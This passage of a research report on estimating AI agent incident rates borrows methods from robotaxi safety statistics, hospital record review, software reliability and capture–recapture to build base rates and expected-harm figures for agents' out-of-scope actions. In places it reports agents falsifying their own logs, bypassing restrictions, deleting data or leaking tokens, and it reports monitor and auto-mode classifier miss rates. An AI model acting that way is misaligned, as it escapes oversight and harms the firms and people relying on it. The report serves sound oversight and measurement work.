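The result means that a search of filings would miss nearly all the incidents that journalists and researchers had already found. It doesn't show that companies illegally concealed the other 98%, because the law requires them to disclose only what matters to investors, and a harm to strangers may have no noticeable effect on a large company's finances. Filings can't provide incident rates either, because companies don't have to disclose how often the AI system ran. The incidents also cover AI of all kinds over a decade, so the 2% can't serve as the disclosure probability for agents.

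### What a count can show without a denominator

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more of the failures, or companies may be using twice as much AI. Each explanation calls for a different policy, and a count alone can't distinguish between them. Santoro came to this view while advising the project behind Mengesha and colleagues' framework.

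Santoro also shows that the choice of denominator affects how risky a system appears. A hospital could measure exposure by counting AI outputs, decisions in which a doctor responds to AI advice, or patient visits in which AI plays any role. Suppose AI contributes to harm in ten cases over 5,000 visits, 20,000 decisions and one million outputs. The rate is 1 in 500 visits, 1 in 2,000 decisions or 1 in 100,000 outputs. All three are correct, but a vendor will probably prefer to quote the lowest. Agent developers can similarly choose to count runs, actions or customers.

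But many safety decisions don't need a rate. One confirmed case proves that a type of failure can happen, and its details may be enough to prevent a repeat. A company that learns how agents uploaded private files to a public website can block such sites without knowing how often this happened. OpenAI's preference for new mechanisms is sensible for this purpose, even though it makes the number of reports useless for measuring trends.

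Counts can also reveal gaps in safety tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker has planted instructions in text that the agent reads. The registry has 92 records of failures without any attacker, including agents that deleted data or published something nobody had asked them to publish. Passing all 1,054 tests would not show how an agent handles those situations. This would be true even if the 92 records were a tiny and unrepresentative share of all such failures.

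Catalogues also provide information on severity. Trout and colleagues infer that the worst possible incidents are becoming more serious, because invented refund policies in 2022 were followed by lawsuits over deaths in 2025. More capable systems may well explain this, but the worst case on record also tends to get worse as incidents accumulate, even if each incident is no more likely to be severe. If one incident in 10,000 is fatal, there is a 10% chance of at least one death among the first 1,000 incidents and a 95% chance among the first 30,000. The first death shows that insurers and regulators have to plan for such cases, but they would need the number of runs to know whether another death has become more likely per run.

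## How road safety and hospitals obtained usable rates

US authorities count road deaths and also estimate how far people drive, so they have the denominator that AI incident catalogues lack. In 2013, 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

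### Miles needed to show that driverless cars are safe

If the cars cause no deaths, the calculation is the one behind the rule of three, with miles in place of runs:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail to drive 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, while the safer cars would cause 1.5 and have only a 22% chance of causing none.

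Proving an improvement takes much longer, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

where H is the human death rate and λ is the true rate for the driverless cars. The value 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars are 20% safer, n is about 11 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. If they are only 5% safer, n is 215 billion miles.

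| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than for human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

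These distances are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that the human rate is known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the rate driverless cars have to beat changes over time.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until very many of them are on the roads. A fleet of 10,000 could cover 275 million miles in about six weeks, but this would expose the public to the risk being measured. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

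### Waymo's record after 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the first calculation. Waymo (2026) reported that month that the total had been more than 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

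| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Three serious crashes are enough for a firm conclusion because the difference is large. The exact interval for three events is 0.62 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Demonstrating a 20% reduction in the same outcome would have taken about 590 million miles.

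The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and in 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. They were in 88 rear-end collisions, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. All these counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The benchmark depends heavily on location. For injury crashes, it is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. It also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle.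 Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the crash rate would make its cars look about 75% worse than they are.

Police never hear about some human crashes, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal road safety agency. The agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Kalra and Paddock cited an earlier estimate that 25% go unreported, which would make the reduction 80%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so its figures for those may understate the improvement.

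In *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (2026), Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete and question how the company presents its technology. Lin and colleagues note that the comparison was possible only because Waymo had access to its own mileage, but that the company's involvement makes transparent methods and independent replication important. They also warn against extending such results beyond the conditions studied. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snow and that it can't adjust for the time of day. It classes a crash's severity as unknown when it can't obtain a police report. If three of those crashes were serious, the 95% reduction would fall to 90%.

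The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims over 25 million miles to check the effect of older cars. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

Outsiders can repeat much of the analysis because Waymo publishes its mileage and the official report number of each crash. The federal crash database alone would not be enough because it doesn't relate crashes to exposure, such as miles driven. The reports that AI laws require have the same limitation.

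### When minor crashes predict serious ones

The precision of a rate depends on how many events it includes, and an estimate to within 20% needs about 96 events. Waymo's cars have 96 injury crashes roughly every 140 million miles. At their current rate, they would need to drive about 8.7 billion miles to have 96 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only three deaths over those miles, though a national average is a poor benchmark for city streets.

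Minor crashes can be used to predict serious ones only if the ratio between them stays the same, and in Waymo's case it didn't. About one in 18 injury crashes in the human benchmark is serious, compared with one in 61 for Waymo. If serious crashes had fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes, Waymo would have had about ten, but it had only three.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a driverless system causes 7.7 injuries per 100 million miles, 90% fewer than human drivers, but has a rare fault that kills two people over the same distance. Injuries and deaths together are still 88% below the human total, yet the system is almost twice as deadly. Waymo includes deaths in its injury categories so that fatal crashes can't be left out of the count, but in this example the total would still hide the higher death rate.

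For coding agents, the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts that OpenAI recorded by March could reveal a trend long before severe incidents do. But they would predict severe incidents only if both had the same causes. An agent that bypasses a file restriction to finish its task may have much in common with one that breaks into a website to do so. An attack that depends on hundreds of agents exchanging messages, however, may have no minor version to count.

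### What a software change does to the evidence

Driverless cars and agents run on software that developers keep changing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether testing can establish the reliability that aircraft need, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They started with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

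t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. To give it a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, the observer would need to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. By the same formula, ten million agent runs without an incident give a 50% chance of no incidents in the next ten million runs and a 1% chance of none in the next billion.

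Anyone who claims a much lower failure rate after a short test must therefore rely mainly on other evidence, such as the developer's record. That evidence is also limited. If n previous products all met the requirement and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. An 8% chance of falling short may be acceptable for an office program but not for an aircraft. The formula also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

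Fixing software faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In tests of one military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be than the old one. Testers have to run the software for a long time after a fix to be confident that it is even as reliable as before.

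Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes for each. The company relies on separate tests to decide whether a new release is safe. Suppose one release drove 50 million miles without a serious crash. The upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be 0.06 per million miles, 71% below the human benchmark. If it also caused no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would still be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. An agent developer that replaces its model every few months has the same problem, because each version may run long enough to measure the rate of common failures but not of rare ones.

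In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, the result depends more on whether the simulation is realistic and detects every failure. They also wrote that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and the available evidence, and that their first paper was commonly misread as setting a fixed limit.

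Designers can also combine separate safety mechanisms instead of relying on one extremely reliable program. British nuclear guidelines from the time of the first paper encouraged this by not allowing anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in one run in 10,000, and an independent control fails to block one attempt in 1,000. The action then succeeds in one run in ten million. Showing this directly would take about 30 million runs in which the action never succeeds. Testing the parts separately would take about 30,000 runs in which the agent never attempts the action, and 3,000 attempts that the control always blocks. This shortcut works only if the control doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the agent, and experiments found that separately written programs often failed on the same difficult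 inputs.

### Harm that hospital staff did not report

Harm in a hospital is easier to miss than a car crash because the patients are already ill. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater…* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) measured how much of this harm staff reported. The study used a random sample of 795 adults who were admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004 and stayed for more than 24 hours. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes.

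The study compared three ways of finding harm in the same patients: the hospitals' voluntary reports, a program that searches discharge codes for signs of harm, and the Global Trigger Tool, a structured review of patient records. Reviewers using the tool search each record for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote, and investigate further when they find one. A doctor then checks their conclusions. The study defined an adverse event as an unintended physical injury from medical care that required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or that led to death.

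| Method | Adverse events found | Share of affected patients identified in one hospital's detailed check |
|---|---|---|
| Structured record review | 354 | 94.9% |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

Record review found almost 90 times as many adverse events as voluntary reports did. The "ten times" in the paper's title compares record review with discharge codes. About a third of hospital stays involved an adverse event.

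Minor harm explains only part of the gap. Of the 354 events, 204 caused temporary harm that needed treatment but did not prolong the stay. The other 150 were more serious, and voluntary reports covered only four such events. The reviewers found 14 events that required life-saving treatment and four that ended in death, but staff had reported none of either kind. People who overlook minor cases may also fail to report the worst ones.

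The three counts add up to 393, which Classen and colleagues give as the combined total, so either no two methods found the same event or the total includes duplicates. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, instead describes the 393 as the events that expert chart review found. Under either description, staff reported about 1% of the events.

That figure can't be applied to hospitals in general, because these three were teaching hospitals with complex cases and unusually strong safety programmes. The definition also included harm that nobody could have prevented, which staff may not have considered reportable. But record review misses events that left no trace in the record, so even 354 is probably too low.

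### Auditing a random sample of agent runs

An AI developer can estimate its own unreported incidents in the same way. It needs a random sample from a complete list of runs, including any with monitoring off. Reviewers who don't know which runs produced reports search the sampled logs for triggers, such as a connection to an unapproved address, a credential the agent was never given or a change to the monitoring software. When they find a trigger, they read the full record of that run. A second team reads a smaller sample in full to find incidents the triggers miss, as in the detailed check at one of the three hospitals.

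Suppose staff report 20 out-of-scope actions in a million runs, and an audit of 2,000 random runs finds ten. The estimated total is 5,000, with a 95% range of about 2,400 to 9,200. Over that range, staff reported between 0.2% and 0.8% of the actions. Without the audit, the developer might have taken 20 per million as the true rate.

A random audit is inefficient for rarer incidents, but it can be combined with a monitor. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of the million runs. Reviewers confirm 400 incidents among them, then audit 3,000 of the unflagged runs and find nothing. By the rule of three, up to about 1,000 incidents could remain among the unflagged runs, so the monitor may have caught as few as 29% of all incidents. If the reviewers audit 30,000 unflagged runs and still find nothing, at most about 100 incidents remain and the monitor caught at least 80%.

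The audit depends on accurate records. Doctors and nurses write a patient's record, but an agent produces part of its own log and can falsify it, as some agents did during the Hugging Face attack. Reviewers should also have records that the agent can't change, such as network traffic logged by a separate system.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A mile of driving is a much more uniform unit than an agent run, which may last anywhere from seconds to more than 30 hours. Human drivers in San Francisco do have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, but Waymo can correct for that with local data.

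Agents' tasks and permissions also vary more than a robotaxi's. A robotaxi always drives passengers on roads the company has chosen, while the same agent may summarise a document for one customer and manage servers for another, where a mistake could affect thousands of people. A single average would describe neither customer's risk, so a developer would need separate rates for different tasks and permissions.

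Many copies of an agent can fail together. A bad software release could also affect Waymo's whole fleet, but most crashes involve only one of its cars. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents at once. A rate that assumes independent failures can therefore be accurate for a single run but greatly understate the chance that hundreds go wrong on the same day.

Most crashes and hospital injuries are accidents, so their past frequency is some guide to the future, though Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a risk for driverless cars. People may also attack AI agents deliberately, by looking for inputs that make them fail. If one web page in ten million contains text that an agent would wrongly obey, an agent that reads pages at random will rarely encounter it, but an attacker who discovers the wording can put it on thousands of pages.

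## The base rates needed to judge the risk of out-of-scope actions

To judge the risk from out-of-scope actions, an operator needs to know how much its agents run, how often they act out of scope, how many of those actions aren't blocked, and how much harm the unblocked actions do. It also needs to know the probability that it detects an out-of-scope action, because it can't count actions that nobody notices. None of the main sources provides all of this.

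| Source | Exposure | Out-of-scope actions | Detection probability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial surveys of companies | Not measured | Share of organisations with at least one incident | Not measured | Types of impact, no amounts |
| OpenAI's internal coding agents, March 2026 | Tens of millions of runs | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none of top severity | Checked only against employees' reports | Severity ratings |
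| Anthropic's hacking tests | 141,006 runs, an unknown share of them open to the internet | Six runs, successful intrusions only | Rough, from one incident that the first search missed | Case by case |
| AISI's hacking tests | 122 runs | Ten runs, including failed attempts | Probably high, because specialists examined every run | Case by case |
| Public incident catalogues | Not measured | Hundreds to thousands of entries | Unknown | Categories or severity ratings |
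| Mandatory incident reports | Not required | Only events above a legal threshold | Unknown | Legal categories |

The two sets of hacking tests come closest to providing the needed base rates, but a company whose agents answer customers' emails can't use rates from agents whose task was to break into computers.

### Expected yearly harm

If N is the number of runs in a year, the quantities combine as

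expected yearly harm = Σ N × r × u × L,

where the sum runs over severity levels. At each level, r is the average number of out-of-scope actions that an agent attempts per run, u is the chance that nothing stops such an action before it takes effect, and L is the mean harm from actions that do take effect.

In a similar formula by Srivastava and Sah, the chance that a failure causes harm equals the chance that a faulty output takes effect, provided that every faulty output that takes effect does harm. A firm can measure this chance by testing its controls, without waiting for harm to occur. The derivation assumes that stricter oversight doesn't change how often the system fails. That may be wrong for agents, which sometimes look for ways around restrictions, so a firm should measure r and u with the same controls in place.

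The severity level should depend on the harm an action could have caused, because otherwise every blocked attempt would count as harmless. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour by its agents, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared code project. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. The deleted branches may be a minor loss if someone has a copy, but the attempt to change the database could be severe even if it failed.

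L has to be the mean rather than the median, because a few incidents can account for most of the harm, as in cybercrime. It should also include harm to outsiders, which a firm's own accounts may leave out.

The table applies the equation to a firm with 10 million runs a year, using invented figures.

| Severity | Attempts a year (N × r) | Chance of not being stopped (u) | Mean harm (L) | Expected yearly harm |
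|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1,000 | 50% | $200 | $100,000 |
| Moderate | 20 | 25% | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Severe | 1 | 20% | $20 million | $4 million |

Severe actions account for 92% of the total, but the firm will have the least data on them. If it detects half of all severe attempts and sees none in a year, the upper bound on the actual number is six a year. The expected harm from severe actions could then be anything from zero to $24 million.

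Uncertainty about the other terms adds to this. If each of the four terms in the equation is uncertain by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the product of the terms is uncertain by a factor of nine.

The equation gives an average over many years, so it doesn't show how bad a single year could be. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause losses at many firms at once. An insurer that covers those firms needs to estimate how large that combined loss could be, as well as the average.

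### Measuring exposure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what a developer can learn about exposure. It analysed 998,481 randomly selected tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

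Even if only a small share of agents' actions are irreversible, the total can be large. If runs average 100 actions and 0.8% of those are irreversible, 10 million runs include 8 million irreversible actions. A firm might reasonably track these separately, because backups and corrections can limit the harm from most other actions.

Claude estimated the percentages, and Anthropic found that it tended to report human involvement where there was none. Claude also couldn't tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated. Because the sample consists of single calls, agents that make many calls per task count for more than agents that make few.

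Supervision also varied with the task, with a person involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If agents misbehave most where supervision is weakest, multiplying overall averages underestimates how many out-of-scope attempts get through. Suppose that half of a firm's runs are simple, with one attempt per million runs, and half are complex, with nine. If people supervise 87% of the simple runs and 67% of the complex ones, and stop every attempt they supervise, 1.55 attempts per million runs get through. Multiplying the average attempt rate by the average share of unsupervised runs gives only 1.15. This is another reason to keep separate rates for different tasks and permissions.

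How long agents work also varies widely, which affects any rate per run. A turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasts until the agent stops or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

In a separate Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users averaged 20 hours a week. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 users would accumulate about a million hours of use a year. The agent may be idle for some of that time while users read and type.

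Developers can't measure all of these base rates themselves. Anthropic can follow a whole run in Claude Code, but it can't reliably link the separate requests that customers' own agents send to its models. It can count those agents' actions, but only the customers can count their runs. Lin and colleagues suggest that evaluators specify the outcome, exposure, operating conditions and comparison before interpreting operational data. Evaluators could do this for agents if they had a log of each run's length, actions, permissions and irreversible steps.

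Supervision also changes as people get used to an agent. New Claude Code users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Together, these changes could raise or lower u, so a firm should measure it again from time to time.

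### Planted events and audits

A monitor that blocks an action lowers u, while one that only raises an alert afterwards affects the detection probability. A firm can test either kind by planting out-of-scope actions. If it plants 29 and the monitor catches them all, the firm can be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 90% of similar actions. To be equally confident that it catches at least 99%, the firm would need to plant 299 and have the monitor catch them all.

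The result depends heavily on what the testers plant, as shown by tests of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action can go ahead so the user doesn't have to approve it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that Anthropic found the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic cases but 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be about 8% to 30%. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* also reports the 17% figure and notes that Anthropic doesn't consider auto mode a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

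BestHub also describes an outside stress test with 128 scenarios based on routine tasks, such as restarting a service or deleting old branches. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%). The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some actions, such as editing files within the project, without checking them with the classifier. A test of the classifier alone would not have found this problem.

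If no other control is in place, these miss rates estimate u. For the same number of attempts, the expected harm would be 14 times as high at a miss rate of 81% as at 5.7%. A firm should therefore model its planted actions on real incidents, test the whole system, and include cases in which the agent hides what it does.

Random audits of transcripts can find kinds of incidents that nobody thought to plant, much as reviews of patient records find harm that hospital staff did not report. They work better when the firm focuses on the runs that could do the most damage. If an audit of 3,000 out of a million runs finds nothing, that is still consistent with about 1,000 incidents, some of which may be in the riskiest runs. Suppose that 10,000 of the million runs include an irreversible action. If reviewers instead audit 3,000 of those 10,000 and find nothing, that is consistent with at most eight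 of them containing an incident, provided the reviewers recognise every incident they read.

### Capture–recapture

A firm can compare two independent searches to estimate how many incidents it missed, just as it can to estimate how many unknown agents it has. Biologists use this method to count animals, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that others have used it to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

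Suppose a firm's monitoring finds 40 incidents, outsiders report 20, and 10 appear in both lists. Monitoring found half of the outsiders' incidents, so the estimated total is

40 × 20 / 10 = 80.

The two lists contain 50 different incidents out of an estimated total of about 80, so about 30 remain unknown. Because only ten incidents appear on both lists, the total is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 120.

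This assumes that outsiders are just as likely to report an incident that monitoring missed as one that it found. If they aren't, the estimate becomes

total = 50 + 30θ,

where θ is the odds ratio, meaning the odds that outsiders report an incident if monitoring found it, divided by the odds if monitoring missed it.

| θ | Estimated total | Share that monitoring found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 62% |
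| 1 | 80 | 50% |
| 2 | 110 | 36% |
| 5 | 200 | 20% |

For agents, θ is probably above 1, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both monitoring and outsiders to find. Suppose there were 200 incidents, of which 40 were conspicuous and 160 were hidden. Monitoring and outsiders each independently found 20 of the conspicuous incidents, and 10 of these were found by both. Monitoring also found 20 of the hidden incidents, while outsiders found none. The two lists would again have 40 and 20 incidents with 10 in common, so the simple formula would give a total of 80 instead of 200.

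Publicity has the same effect. If outsiders reported five of the ten shared incidents only because the firm had already disclosed them, those five aren't independent discoveries. Removing them leaves 15 incidents on the outsiders' list, five of them shared, and raises the estimate to 120.

The estimate can also be too high if monitoring mostly catches misuse of internal files while outsiders notice only what agents do on public websites, because the two sets of incidents then overlap less than they would by chance.

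The two lists can't determine θ, because any value of θ fits the same three counts. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) models dependence between sources explicitly, along with differences in how easy people are to find. Applied to survivors of the September 11 attacks and the Gulf War, the model indicated that earlier studies had missed more cases than they estimated. But such a model depends on its own assumptions about how the sources are related.

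A random audit is a better second source, because the firm can choose which runs to audit without regard to what monitoring found. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) tests this combination in simulations. With about 1,000 true cases and a random sample of 300, adding capture–recapture to the estimate from the random sample reduced the average width of the 95% interval from 1,079 cases to 915. The gain is modest, but a firm that already has both sources can get it with little extra work.

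It also has to record which source found each incident. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for when two inspectors report only totals, but knowing which defects both found should give a more precise estimate.

### Forecasting rare, severe events

Few firms will see enough severe incidents to estimate their rate directly. Near misses can help if a firm knows how often its controls fail. Suppose its controls block 300 real attempts to delete a live database in a year, and also blocked all 300 attempts planted as a test. At most about 1% of such attempts get through, so the firm should expect no more than about three successful deletions a year. This estimate doesn't include attempts that take a route the controls don't cover.

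The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues can work even if the unwanted behaviour never appears in an ordinary test. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model will respond with that behaviour, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a specific one. They then convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a line to the ten highest scores to predict the highest score in a larger set of queries.

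On this scale, a straight line means −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The riskiest query in 10,000 should have a chance of about 0.2%, the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest in a million about 6.5%.

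Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst case among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method also predicted fairly accurately how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, but an agent with real tools may behave differently.

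The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and it can fail badly if a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models tested, the method underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The paper proposes training the model to make the forecast more accurate. In a simulated grid with rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, though the grid is much simpler than the company systems an agent might have access to.

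Other researchers estimate the probability of a rare response to one particular query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single response is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

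To avoid so much sampling, they alter the model to make harmful responses more common and then correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain response, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of an event. Importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But rewording a query could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is weak evidence about deployment as a whole.

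*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended importance sampling to events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples per estimate from the altered model were enough to keep 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average. The tests covered only two small models, and only events whose true probability could be established independently. The rarest events tested were appearances of particular tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces. Such events are much easier to define than an agent's misuse of its permissions.

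Deliberately searching for failures can't replace these methods because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. For agents, even a good estimate of the model's responses is not enough, because what an agent does next also depends on websites, files and other agents. Sampling a task thousands of times also takes a lot of compute if each run lasts hours.

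### How many runs a firm would need

Suppose that a firm with 10 million comparable runs a year wants to show with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one serious incident a year on average. The rate must be below one in 10 million runs. If the firm detects half of all serious incidents and finds none, it needs

n = 3 / (0.0000001 × 0.5) = 60 million runs,

or six years of use. A single detected incident would raise the requirement to about 95 million runs.

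As with driverless cars, even a firm that meets its target will often fail this test. If its true rate is one serious incident every two years, it has only a 22% chance of detecting none in six years. If the rate is one every ten years, the chance is 74%.

The firm also has to estimate its detection probability, which it can do by planting incidents and counting how many it catches. If it plants 100 and catches 50, it can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 41% of incidents, and the number of runs required rises to about 73 million. If it plants ten and catches five, the lower limit is 22% and the number of runs required is about 135 million.

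Suppose that serious incidents come in batches of ten because agents share a faulty configuration. To average fewer than one bad run a year, the firm must then have fewer than one batch in ten years. If monitoring misses half of the batches, the firm needs 600 million runs, or 60 years. If monitoring instead has an independent 50% chance of catching each bad run, it will almost certainly catch at least one in any batch of ten, so 30 years are enough. Both periods are far longer than any current agent will be in use.

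| Conditions, with no incidents detected | Runs needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, all incidents detectable | 30 million | 3 |
| Independent runs, half of incidents detectable | 60 million | 6 |
| Batches of ten, almost all batches detectable | 300 million | 30 |
| Batches of ten, half of batches detectable | 600 million | 60 |

If the firm replaces its model every four months, each version makes only about 3.3 million runs. Even if the runs are independent and the firm detects no incidents, the upper bound on that version's rate is 18 serious incidents a year, so the firm cannot show from one version's record alone that it meets its target.

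Earlier versions may provide some evidence. If each replacement halves the weight of all earlier runs, the firm's record will never be worth more than about 6.7 million runs, however long the firm continues, and the upper bound will never fall below nine incidents a year. To reach the equivalent of 60 million runs, each new version would have to keep about 94% of the weight of earlier runs. That might be reasonable for a small update, but it is hard to defend for a model that can work for much longer or use new tools.

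Pooling data would be faster. Eighteen firms of this size could together make 60 million runs with the same version in four months, though their tasks, permissions and monitoring would have to be similar enough for the data to be combined. But the version would be due for replacement by then, so the result would mostly help the firms decide how much to trust the next one.

### Decisions that weaker evidence can support

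Many decisions depend on how much a control reduces harm, which a firm can often estimate without knowing the incident rate. In the equation, halving u halves the expected harm whatever r is, provided the control doesn't change the agent's behaviour. For the trading firm Knight Capital, Srivastava and Sah assume that a halt switch and human approval would have reduced the share of failures that did harm from 90% to 15%. The expected loss then falls by 83%, whether failures are common or rare. Another firm could replace these assumed percentages with its own measurements by testing its controls.

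Limiting permissions is the clearest case. An agent that drafts replies to customers doesn't need to delete records. Removing that permission has little downside and prevents one kind of harm almost completely. Backups reduce L in a similar way. A firm can also start agents with read-only access and expand their permissions in stages, which limits the harm while the firm collects data.

Comparing models or safeguards takes far fewer runs than proving that a rate is very low. If one model acts out of scope in 5% of runs of a difficult test and another in 2.5%, about 900 runs of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it would justify choosing the second model for similar work, even though neither percentage is the rate in ordinary use.

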